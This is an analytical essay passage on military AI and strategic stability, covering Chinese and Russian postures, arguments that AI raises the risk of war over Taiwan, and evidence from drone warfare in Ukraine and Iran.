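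The greatest danger for Beijing would be an American lead in AI that threatened China's nuclear forces. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike. American AI might help find China's mobile missiles and submarines, and missile defences might then stop the few warheads China could still launch. China's State Council Information Office comes close to this argument when it lists missile defence and military AI together among developments that are changing the balance between attack and defence. It does not explicitly connect AI to finding hidden missiles, so that link is an inference, though an obvious one for a nuclear planner.

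China is responding by improving its early warning, the speed of its response, and its missiles' ability to survive an attack and penetrate defences. The Pentagon believes the nuclear build-up is also meant to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Both motives are probably at work. The first is a problem for Schmidt and Work, who want an AI lead for conventional deterrence, because Beijing cannot be sure that the United States would use the lead only for that. If China builds more nuclear weapons as insurance, the lead will have weakened arms-race stability, even if it also made an invasion of Taiwan less likely.

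### Russia

Russia has much more recent experience of war than China and a much weaker technology industry. Its interest in linking sensors to precision weapons dates from the Soviet era, when Marshal Ogarkov's generation planned a "reconnaissance-strike complex" to answer the American one. Russia's 2014 military doctrine listed drones, autonomous vessels and robotic weapons among the features of modern conflict. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world", and added that no one should monopolise it. But the 2019 national AI strategy dealt almost entirely with civilian uses.

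The war in Ukraine made military AI more urgent for Russia. Its defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022 and a drone centre called Rubicon in 2024, and by late 2025 it had formed a separate branch for unmanned systems. Apart from a partly automated nuclear launch system inherited from the Soviet Union, most of Russia's known military automation is in individual drones, mainly because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

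Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly choose its own targets, used an American Nvidia processor in a Chinese minicomputer. The parts are evidence of what the drone could do, but not of how often it attacks without an operator. Ukraine wants tighter sanctions and Russian manufacturers want sales, so both have reason to overstate its abilities. Russia also counters jamming without AI, by having many of its drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the operator's commands.

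In a war with NATO, Russia would face stronger air forces and a far larger economy. Cheap autonomous drones could use up expensive Western interceptors and replace some of the soldiers Russia has lost. Russia has long relied on nuclear threats to make up for conventional weakness, and in November 2024 it widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. Better drones could reduce that reliance. They could also make Moscow more willing to start a conventional war while still using the nuclear threat to discourage NATO from joining in.

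## The case that military AI makes war more likely

Schmidt and Work ask how to deter a government that wants to attack, while their critics worry more about governments that would rather not fight. The critics argue that military AI could make a war over Taiwan more likely even if neither Washington nor Beijing wants one and each buys the technology only because it fears the other. Leaders would have less time to think, moving first would bring a bigger advantage, and neither side could tell how strong the other was. Competition would also push armed forces to use software before it was ready, and relying on machines would make using force seem to carry little risk.

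The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out much of this case in "When Speed Kills", which examines two features of autonomous weapons, faster operation and reduced human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer went further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), concluding that such weapons would start an arms race and make crises less stable, and that governments should ban them. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so they are not neutral. Horowitz has also written many of the best replies to critics of military AI. His later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), gave the arguments on both sides and found too little evidence to settle the matter.

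### Less time to decide

AI speeds up detection, analysis and communication simultaneously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) calls this the most structurally significant way military AI affects stability. Under time pressure, officials check fewer sources and involve fewer people in the decision. A leader who asks for more time may look weak.

Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two swarms of armed drones patrol close together. Each side has programmed its swarm to react to an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and the two swarms start firing at each other without either government having decided to fight. Nobody could have tested beforehand how the swarms would interact, because rivals do not give each other access to their weapons.

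Interacting algorithms have already run out of control in commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million on Amazon, though nobody bought it. High-speed trading did more damage in the New York "flash crash" of May 2010, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that states have no higher authority that could suspend a battle in the same way.

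Even when people make every decision, they need time to check whether an alarm is false. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 2% chance that the United States is about to attack. Their warning software detects 90% of real preparations, but it raises an alarm in 5% of cases when nothing is happening. After one alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 27%. If a second, independent source of the same quality then detects no preparations, the chance falls to about 4%. Leaders who have two minutes to decide, rather than an hour, may have to act on the first alarm without waiting for the second source.

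The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in wars for decades without going to war with each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute that record partly to direct communication and to having hours to decide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about hotlines, which are of little use if the fighting moves faster than leaders can talk.

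Horowitz replies that faster software can give leaders more time. If a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and staff need six to confirm the launch, software that confirms it in two leaves the leader ten minutes instead of six. This is a good argument for AI in warning systems if the AI is accurate, but faster weapons could use up the time saved. Horowitz has also warned, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A government that fears losing within hours has a reason to delegate decisions in advance, and extra time does not help a leader who has already delegated the decision.

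### A larger reward for striking first

Work had already conceded that guided weapons favor the side that fires first. AI could increase that advantage by helping the first salvo hit more of the important targets. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms can attack from many directions at once and are hard to stop. A small drone carries at most a few hundred grams of explosive, which will not sink a warship but could wreck an antenna or kill a commander.

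The attack calculation from earlier shows how this could lead a government to start a war that it expects to leave it worse off. Attacking is worth 180p − 90, where p is the attacker's chance of victory, and the status quo is worth 0. Suppose China has a 0.45 chance of winning if it strikes first. That is worth −9, so in calm times it does not attack. If the United States strikes first, China's chance is only 0.2, which is worth −54. Let q be the chance, in Chinese leaders' eyes, that the United States will attack. Waiting is then worth

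q × (−54) + (1 − q) × 0 = −54q

and striking first is better once 54q is greater than 9, which means once q exceeds 1/6. Beijing would still prefer peace, but it accepts a loss of 9 to avoid the risk of losing 54.

If better American targeting software left China with only a 0.05 chance after an American first strike, that would be worth −81, and the threshold would fall to 1/9. If China instead spread out and defended its forces well enough to keep a 0.4 chance, the threshold would rise to 1/2.

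| China's chance of victory if China strikes first | China's chance of victory if the US strikes first | China does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of a US attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 1/2 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 1/6 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/9 |

In the previous example, the single alarm put the chance of an attack at 27%, which would be enough for China to strike in the last two cases. The second look lowered the chance to 4%, at which China would wait in all three. American leaders can make the same calculation, and each side knows that the other is making it, which by itself raises q for both.

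Drawing on James Johnson's work on AI and nuclear strategy, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that even groundless fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

History is more reassuring than this calculation, because true pre-emption has been rare. The calculation also leaves out political consequences like those that restrained Israel in 1973. If lost trade and foreign support lower the value to China of striking first by another 20, from −9 to −29, the threshold rises from 1/6 to more than 1/2. Consequences that serious could outweigh a large military advantage. They would restrain a government less if it could plausibly claim that the other side's machines had fired first.

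### An offset with a date attached

Pre-emption is a danger over hours or days, but an offset can create a motive for preventive war that lasts for years. Suppose Washington announces a programme that in five years will cut China's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.4. An attack is worth +18 to China until the programme is in place and −18 afterwards, when deterrence will work.

On those numbers China might seem ready to attack with or without the announcement. It could still have a reason to wait, though, if it hoped to get Taiwan without a war. Say Beijing sees a 10% chance that Taiwan will accept its terms within five years, which would be worth the full 100. Without the American programme, it can try persuasion first and attack later if that fails. Waiting is worth

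0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 18 = 26.2

which is better than attacking now for 18. With the programme, attacking later no longer pays, so if persuasion fails Beijing is left with the status quo:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

Attacking now is the better choice for Beijing, so the announcement has brought forward the war it was supposed to prevent. Beijing would keep waiting only if it put the chance of a peaceful settlement above 18%, and a programme that made Taiwan feel safer would probably lower that chance.

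Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that leaders who fear a rival's monopoly on advanced AI may turn to preventive action. It notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show both that the temptation is real and that governments can resist it.

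Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint again. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. An attack on data centres might not end a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which makes the island more valuable in an AI race.

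A preventive attack is most tempting when the expected shift in power is sudden and permanent. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Gradual improvements in drones and planning software meet neither condition. But a local war over Taiwan does not require such an advantage, and in the example above, a modest change in the odds was enough.

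Washington could try to reduce its rivals' fear by promising not to exploit its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that such a promise would be hard to make credible if rivals were sure that the United States would gain an overwhelming advantage and use it against them. If they had doubts, reassurance would be easier, because it would only have to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. An American government that advertises its coming superiority removes some of those doubts.

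### Strength that nobody can count or safely show

Schmidt noted that AI is harder to track than warheads, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside but which inspectors could tell apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No instrument can measure the quality of a targeting program in that way.

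Two governments could look at the same forces and both expect to win. If each puts its own chance at 60 percent, at least one is wrong, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100 percent. Talking may not correct the error, because states have private knowledge of their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s. Secret cyberattacks could make the problem worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

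A government could try to correct a rival's estimate by showing what its weapons can do. This does little to weaken older weapons, since a missile has the same range after a public test as before it. Software loses more of its effectiveness because the demonstration helps the rival counter it. If the United States shows that it can pick out disguised missile launchers, China can change the disguises. If the United States shows how its drones cope with jamming, Chinese engineers learn what their next jammer has to do. But if the United States keeps the software hidden, it cannot use it to change China's estimate.

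Suppose a secret American system has already cut China's actual chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.4. Chinese leaders still believe the chance is 0.6, so they attack, and the United States probably wins a war that it wanted to prevent. If the United States reveals the system, China sees that its chance is 0.4 and does not attack. Two years later, Chinese engineers find a countermeasure that raises the chance to 0.55. An attack is then worth +9 to China, so revealing the system has deterred it for only two years.

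Work's answer was to reveal some capabilities and hide others. A government can also let rivals watch a weapon hit its target without showing them the code. Smaller wars elsewhere show what a weapon can do too, and a record in battle is harder to fake than a demonstration. Kempkey and colleagues see these wars as testing grounds for military AI, though they think such testing is also likely to spread the technology and speed up the competition. Alternatively, a government could show that it can replace software faster than a rival can counter it. That might deter for longer, if the rival could be persuaded that the government would keep up that pace.

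This argument weakens Schmidt and Work's case more than the critics' other arguments do, because it suggests that an American lead may fail to prevent the planned attack it is meant to deter. The others mostly concern unplanned wars.

### Pressure to use systems that are not ready

Helen Toner, then at the research centre CSET, explained that if a rival might fight at machine speed, an armed force will want to keep up, even with systems that are not yet secure or robust (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). In March 2016 remarks quoted by Altmann and Sauer, Work admitted that a competitor more willing to delegate decisions to machines might force the United States to reconsider its own limits. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that NSCAI's warning about unintended escalation echoed what arms-control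 experts had told it in November 2020.

People do not reliably catch an unready system's errors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft, and Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, so long use had not fixed the problem. He also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people who monitored events with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

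Horowitz expects such overconfidence to be worst when a technology is new. After some accidents, people may trust it too little, and their trust comes to match its performance only with experience. The most dangerous time is when people are enthusiastic enough to field a system that is still unreliable.

He also makes a strong case that armed forces will resist the pressure. They want weapons that work, and they dislike giving up control of them. The difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its use in the American military. In a survey about a decade ago, soldiers who called in air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

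However, it is mainly officers and soldiers who are cautious, and their political leaders may not be. The January 2026 strategy, with its campaign against "blockers", came from political leaders. Horowitz acknowledges this possibility in a footnote, where he imagines a conflict between armed forces that distrust unproven technology and governments in a hurry to adopt it. The choice of system also depends on how much performance the safer one gives up, since there is little reason to send a riskier drone if the safer one is nearly as good.

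### Force that looks cheap

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons will tempt governments to attack because they put fewer soldiers at risk, cost less and, in swarms, are hard to stop. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, said that drones already in use make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory.

In the calculation for a war over Taiwan, reducing the losses from fighting makes little difference. If they fall from 10 to 2, the chance of victory that an attacker needs drops only from 0.5 to about 0.46, because the loss from defeat, at 80, matters far more. The effect is larger for a raid. Suppose success is worth 10, failure means a loss of 5, and the risk to pilots counts as another loss of 5 whatever the outcome. If p is the chance of success, the raid is worth 15p − 10, so it needs a two-in-three chance of success. If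 drones replace the pilots and reduce that second loss from 5 to 1, the raid is worth 15p − 6 and needs only a 0.4 chance.

Cheap machines should lead to more small clashes before they lead to more large wars. The danger is that a small clash grows into a large war. The constant close contact involved in the "dynamic deterrence" that Lyons and colleagues propose would create many opportunities for that.

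Unmanned weapons can also make it easier to stop a conflict from escalating. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found that harder to say if Iran had killed a crew. Altmann and Sauer themselves accept that a weapon's low price does not make its use more likely, and base their argument on the combination of low cost, low risk and swarms.

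### Whether this is an arms race

Altmann and Sauer use a 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, under which a deployment is destabilising if it is likely to provoke the other side into a deployment of its own, which then provokes a still larger one from the first side. Some current programmes fit this definition. Replicator was a response to China's numerical advantage, and the PLA is seeking software to find American submarines. Other programmes would exist even if no rival had built something similar. Russia automates its drones because of jamming in Ukraine, and the Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to save staff time. American spending is also not yet at the level of an all-out arms race, since a Senate committee would fund only a small part of the request for autonomous warfare.

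The term "arms race" describes AI as a whole less well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars agree a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI. That wider race is partly about profit, and perhaps also about prestige, as the race to the Moon was. Rendall and colleagues see a narrative of a race with China taking hold in the United States, but they do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that the narrative could provoke the race it describes. They also think the term "arms race" hides the danger that people could lose control of the technology altogether, in which case neither country would win.

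The arms race before 1914 ended in war, but the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union did not. The risk of war depended on the kinds of weapons the two superpowers bought as well as the number. Fear of a first strike led both to put missiles on submarines, which could survive an attack and so made attacking less attractive. They also built missiles with several warheads each, which made attacking more attractive because one missile could destroy several of the other side's.

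Military AI can make striking first either less or more attractive. Software that lets scattered units keep fighting after they lose their headquarters reduces the gain from a first strike, as missile submarines do. Software that finds a rival's launchers for a first salvo increases that gain, much as extra warheads do. Washington and Beijing want both kinds, and competition alone gives them no reason to prefer the safer one. During the Cold War, treaties helped steer the superpowers toward safer weapons by limiting missile defences and warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

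## Whether an AI lead would last and decide a war

Schmidt and Work hope an American lead in AI would deter China, while their critics fear it could frighten China into striking first. Both sides assume the lead would change who would win a war. Other scholars doubt this, arguing that military power comes mostly from training, organisation, industry and judgment, that commercial AI spreads quickly, and that armies soon find ways to counter whatever they cannot copy. The wars in Ukraine and Iran offer some evidence, though most of it concerns cheap drones rather than the most advanced AI models.

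### The sceptics' case

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that how much an armed force gains from an invention depends on what the invention costs and how far the force must reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the years between the world wars, and by 1942 the American and Japanese navies were well ahead. An early lead may therefore not last. But the theory also gives Schmidt and Work some support, because a change that requires painful reorganisation spreads slowly, and a force that managed it might stay ahead for years.

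In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz wrote that a lead would be short if commercial companies drove the technology, but could last longer if the useful systems were purely military or needed computing power that few countries could afford. Drone guidance runs on cheap processors that anyone can order, so a lead in it would probably be short. A lead in the largest AI models could last longer because they need so much computing power, although the Chinese army can already buy capable ones within China.

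In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. A military decision also needs data, a judgment about which outcomes matter, and someone to act on it. Software might estimate an 80% chance that a vehicle under a net is a missile launcher. The decision to destroy it, which could kill a family next door or widen the war, depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, and an opponent has more reason to attack both. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where data is plentiful and the goal is clear, and to disappoint elsewhere.

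AI has since taken on some of the work they assigned to people. The Pentagon now wants AI agents to help plan campaigns, which involves weighing options as well as predicting. The data problem has changed less, because nobody has records of a modern war between the United States and China.

In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that tank losses and rates of advance in Ukraine were within the range seen in the world wars. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv and advanced quickly. In the summer of 2023 they attacked deep, mined defences in the south and gained little. The technology had changed much less between those battles than the defences had, and Biddle attributed the different results mainly to how each army trained and deployed its troops. He was writing before drones did most of the killing, so the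 later years of the war are a harder test of his argument.

### What AI does in a drone

The typical drone at the front is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using live video from its onboard camera. Ukraine began using thousands of them in 2023 and Russia soon followed, as Schmidt (2025) writes in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*. Their weakness is the radio link, which jamming can cut and which often fails even without jamming as the drone drops towards the ground.

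AI can take over for that last stretch. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software tracks that patch of the image to steer the drone into the target. Pilots call this pixel lock. Other software navigates without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored maps. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in Ukraine's long-range strikes, an operator flies the drone to a chosen area and the onboard computer then handles navigation and targeting.

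Target recognition software picks out vehicles and other objects in the video. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that the software's range in combat grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre. The software can recognise some decoys and camouflaged targets that fool people, but it needs constant new data as the opponent changes its disguises.

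Pilots flew almost all Ukrainian drones entirely by hand in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought that year, some 10,000, had AI guidance, and cited an estimate that the military wanted at least half to have it in 2025. Use has grown rapidly since then, even if that goal was too ambitious. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale AI targeting began on FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026. One mid-range model, the Hornet, which Axe attributes to Schmidt's venture Swift Beat, can detect, track and attack targets itself and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026).

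These drones still depend on people. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard described the current stage to Euromaidan Press as "task-level autonomy", in which software handles tracking or the final approach while people run the mission (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

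### Hit rates with and without AI

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of successfully engaging its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that a Ukrainian official put the success rate of hand-flown drones at 30–50% in 2024. Compared with that rate, autonomous navigation would raise the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. CSIS also notes that the drones may only need to hit within a reasonable distance of the target, so the higher rate partly reflects a looser standard.

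Pilots are less enthusiastic about pixel lock. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) quotes an experienced officer whose pilots would never use it while they still had video, because for most targets it causes "a massive reduction in effectiveness". Watling, a researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, found that operators valued pixel lock mainly against air defence systems, antennas and other drones, which have regular outlines.

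Jamming probably explains much of the disagreement, because the software's value depends on how often the link fails. In an invented example, a pilot with clear video hits 50% of the time and a pilot whose link fails hits 10%, while pixel lock hits 35% in either case. If jamming cuts the link on half of all flights, hand-flown drones hit 30% of the time and drones that always use pixel lock hit 35%. Pilots who switch to the software only when the link fails hit 42.5%. This fits the sceptics' view that training matters, since crews must know when to switch, but it also shows that the software adds something training cannot supply.

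### How long an advantage lasts

American-supplied GMLRS rockets, which steer partly by satellite, give the clearest record of a weapon losing its edge. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which summarises a RUSI study, gives figures from Ukraine's armed forces:

| Period | Share of rockets that hit | Rockets needed per hit |
|---|---|---|
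| 2022 | Nearly 70% | About 1.4 |
| 2023–2024 | About 30% | About 3.3 |
| 2025 | Often about 8% | About 12.5 |

Russian air defences learned to intercept the rockets, and jamming threw them off course. Each hit in 2025 took about nine times as many rockets as in 2022. The rockets were still useful, and RUSI's researchers thought that better reconnaissance and a different mix of weapons could raise the hit rate again.

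FPV drones have gone through a similar cycle in even less time. Jamming had cut their hit rate by 2024, and both sides answered with fibre-optic cables and AI guidance. Russia also copied Ukraine's drone tactics, which Watling says has reduced the advantage Ukraine gets from them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that in January 2026 Russian developers began fitting large numbers of drones with terminals for Starlink, an American commercial satellite internet service, which extended the drones' range. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Moscow's effort to develop its own military AI.

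An edge in a particular device has therefore lasted from several months to perhaps two years, compared with the quarter-century Work credited to the second offset. The ability to produce the next device lasts longer. The Australian Army Research Centre regards the ability to design, build, adapt and counter drones quickly as a core factor in who fights well, and SCSP's plan to stay ahead by adapting faster rests on the same idea. But Russia has been learning too, and Kaushal, in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, expects the lessons it has built into its organisation to strengthen it more than any specific weapon will.

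The war in Ukraine may also make advantages look shorter-lived than they would be elsewhere. Russian engineers can study wreckage and try a new jammer within days. China doesn't have daily contact with American weapons, so a secret American system might keep its full effect until a war began. If that war lasted only a few weeks, China might not find a countermeasure in time. This is the best answer to the sceptics, and it applies equally to any systems China has kept secret.

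### Did drones cause 96% of Russian casualties?

Schmidt told Gardels that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. The number comes from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*, which attributes 33,988 Russians killed or seriously wounded to drones and 1,363 to artillery. Drones account for 96% of the combined 35,351.

The ministry's total includes no losses from rifles, mines or bombs dropped by aircraft. It comes from a scheme that awards units points for hits they can confirm on video, which drones can record with their own cameras. Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Russia Hits Grim High in March 2026, Losing 35,351 Troops*, acknowledges that Ukraine cannot precisely identify every artillery strike or verify every casualty from small arms. Langford, in *Ukraine claims record Russian losses in March*, reports that nobody has independently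 verified the figures.

Other estimates of the drone share are lower. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, attributes 70% to 80% of the killed and wounded in both armies to drones. The Kyiv Independent reports about 80%, as Schmidt himself did in 2025. If drones caused 33,988 casualties in March and that was 80% of the total, Russia had about 42,500 casualties that month, and other weapons caused about 8,500 of them, not 1,363. The drone share may have risen since 2025, but in March it was probably closer to 80% than to 96%.

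Even 80% is remarkable for a weapon that was hardly used at the start of the war. The figure does not measure the effect of AI, because many of those drones had no AI. It is also weak evidence of who is winning, since artillery caused more casualties than any other weapon in both world wars, which included long stalemates as well as rapid conquests.

### What drones have decided in Ukraine

Ukraine's drones now systematically hunt Russian troops across a belt about 30 kilometres deep. Watling explains that attacks are so hard in these conditions because sensors detect an attacking force as it gathers, so it seldom achieves surprise. Precise weapons then knock out its mine-clearing vehicles before they reach the front, and the defender cuts off supplies to whatever gets through. The Latvian service concluded that drones reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. It estimates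 that Russia increased the share of Ukraine it controlled by well under one percentage point in 2025, while more than 25,000 of its troops were killed or seriously wounded each month.

Some Ukrainian units can still attack successfully. Over five to ten days they map the defences, destroy Russian guns and drone crews further back, and use drones to mine the supply routes. FPV drones then pin the defenders down while armoured vehicles bring up the infantry, if possible in weather bad enough to ground Russian drones. Jamming protects the assault but also disrupts Ukrainian drones, so unguided artillery is especially useful then.

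Officers told Watling that units attacking this way lost about 5% of their force in good terrain and 10% in bad, compared with as much as 50% in failed assaults without these methods. The figures come from only two commanders, who developed the tactics themselves. If they are roughly right, they support Biddle's argument, because units in the same army with access to similar drones got very different results.

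The events of 2026 give more support to the view that AI matters. From the spring, mid-range drones with AI targeting struck Russian supply convoys far behind the front, and Axe thinks these strikes may prove decisive. Russian advances largely stalled. The New York Times' *Russia Is Showing Signs of Weakness in Ukraine. So It Hits Harder* (2026) quotes Watling as saying that Ukraine's gains had turned the tide. Ukrainian troops had also learned to stop the small groups of Russian soldiers who slip between their positions, so AI was not the only change. After more than four years of war, AI seems to have helped Ukraine hold a line and exhaust the attacker, but it has not brought either side a quick victory.

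### Iran and the arithmetic of saturation

American forces had far better technology than Iran when the two countries went to war in February 2026. Gardels describes AI-enabled precision targeting "on a massive scale" in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Targeting software proposes targets faster than analysts can. But a strike looks the same whether software or an analyst found the target, so outside observers cannot tell from the damage alone how much AI contributed.

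Faster targeting also uses up missiles sooner and can lead to more mistaken attacks. A force with 3,000 guided missiles that fires one at each of 100 targets a day can keep going for a month. If software lets it attack 500 a day, the missiles last six days. Suppose also that 2% of proposed targets are wrong, perhaps because a building has changed hands since someone last updated the database, and that reviewers catch half the mistakes. Going from 100 to 500 attacks a day then raises the number of wrong targets attacked from one a day to five, or more if the reviewers have to hurry. The American munitions shortage of 2026 shows that running short of missiles is a real problem for a force that can find targets faster than its factories can replace missiles.

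Iran meanwhile launched waves of cheap attack drones, which the United States and the Gulf states met with expensive missiles. Schmidt considers a hypothetical defence of the Strait of Hormuz that stops 97% of drones and missiles. Out of 1,000 drones, 30 would get through, enough to sink a tanker or set fire to an oil terminal. Insurers would raise their prices, ships would take other routes, and energy would cost more. Schmidt calls such a defence "technically successful and strategically inadequate".

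The defence still makes each successful strike much more expensive. If a drone costs $50,000, the middle of the range that Militarnyi gives for Ukrainian attack drones, and 97% are intercepted, only 30 of every 1,000 get through. Each of those costs the attacker about $1.7 million instead of $50,000, which is close to the price of a cruise missile. That expense makes sense for hitting an oil terminal but not a lorry.

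The defender's greater danger is running out. Suppose each interceptor gets one shot at one drone and succeeds 97% of the time.

| Interceptors available against 1,000 drones | Drones destroyed | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| 800 | 776 | 224 |
| 600 | 582 | 418 |

Better software could raise the success rate from 97% to 99%, which would save 20 targets in the top row. Increasing the number of interceptors from 800 to 1,000 would save 194. AI is more useful here if it makes a cheap interceptor accurate enough to replace an expensive one.

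Schmidt compares Russia's aim of firing 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day with the 600 Patriot interceptors that Lockheed Martin built in 2025. At one Patriot per drone, a year's production would last less than 15 hours. But RUSI's *Four Years On* puts Russian output at more than 6,000 attack drones a month, or roughly 200 a day, and the Latvian service counted 170 to 190 Shahed launches a day in November 2025.

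A sensible defender would not use Patriots that way either. They are mainly for stopping ballistic missiles and aircraft, and one such high-end interceptor can cost as much as 100 Shaheds, according to RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025). Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones against Shaheds instead. Its defence ministry reported that the number of Shaheds and similar drones destroyed this way doubled in March 2026, and that Ukraine intercepted 33,686 Russian drones of all types that month. The gap Schmidt describes is real for ballistic missiles, which no cheap interceptor can stop, but defenders have begun to close it for slow drones.

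Russia, too, uses up interceptors faster than it makes them. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about ten usually get through, so the defences there stop around 90% or a little more. But Russia is too big to defend everywhere.

### Whether cheap precise weapons favour the defender

On land, these weapons favour whoever can stay still and hidden, as the front in Ukraine shows. That supports deterrence by denial, at least against an invasion.

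Drones also make it cheaper to hurt a country from a distance. Cities, refineries and power stations cannot be hidden. Plichta found in *Precise mass in action* that Ukraine's long-range drones did severe harm to Russia even though air defences could shoot them down. Russia launched five times as many attack drones in 2025 as in 2024, according to Ukrinform's *British intelligence*. Neither campaign has forced the other side to give up. A weaker country like Iran can use the same weapons to threaten punishment that it could never have delivered with an air force.

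The advantage of striking first with AI-enabled weapons is clearest in a surprise attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched drones from trucks against bombers parked thousands of kilometres from the front. Kahn, Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield*, see recent Ukrainian and Israeli operations as a turning point in the use of cheap, AI-enabled systems against traditional forces. An attack like Spiderweb is hard to repeat once the victim starts inspecting trucks and building shelters, so most of its value lies in the first strike. Aircraft parked in the open on Okinawa or in eastern China are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

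### What this means for Taiwan

Most kills by FPV drones in Ukraine happen within three kilometres of the front line, and Ukraine's whole drone belt would cover less than a quarter of the 130-kilometre crossing to Taiwan. FPV drones also do not work in bad weather, which is common in the strait. They could not stop an invasion fleet at sea, though they could make landing on the beaches very dangerous. Troops ashore would need a constant supply of ammunition and fuel, and Watling found that supplies are often easier for defenders to hit than the troops waiting for them.

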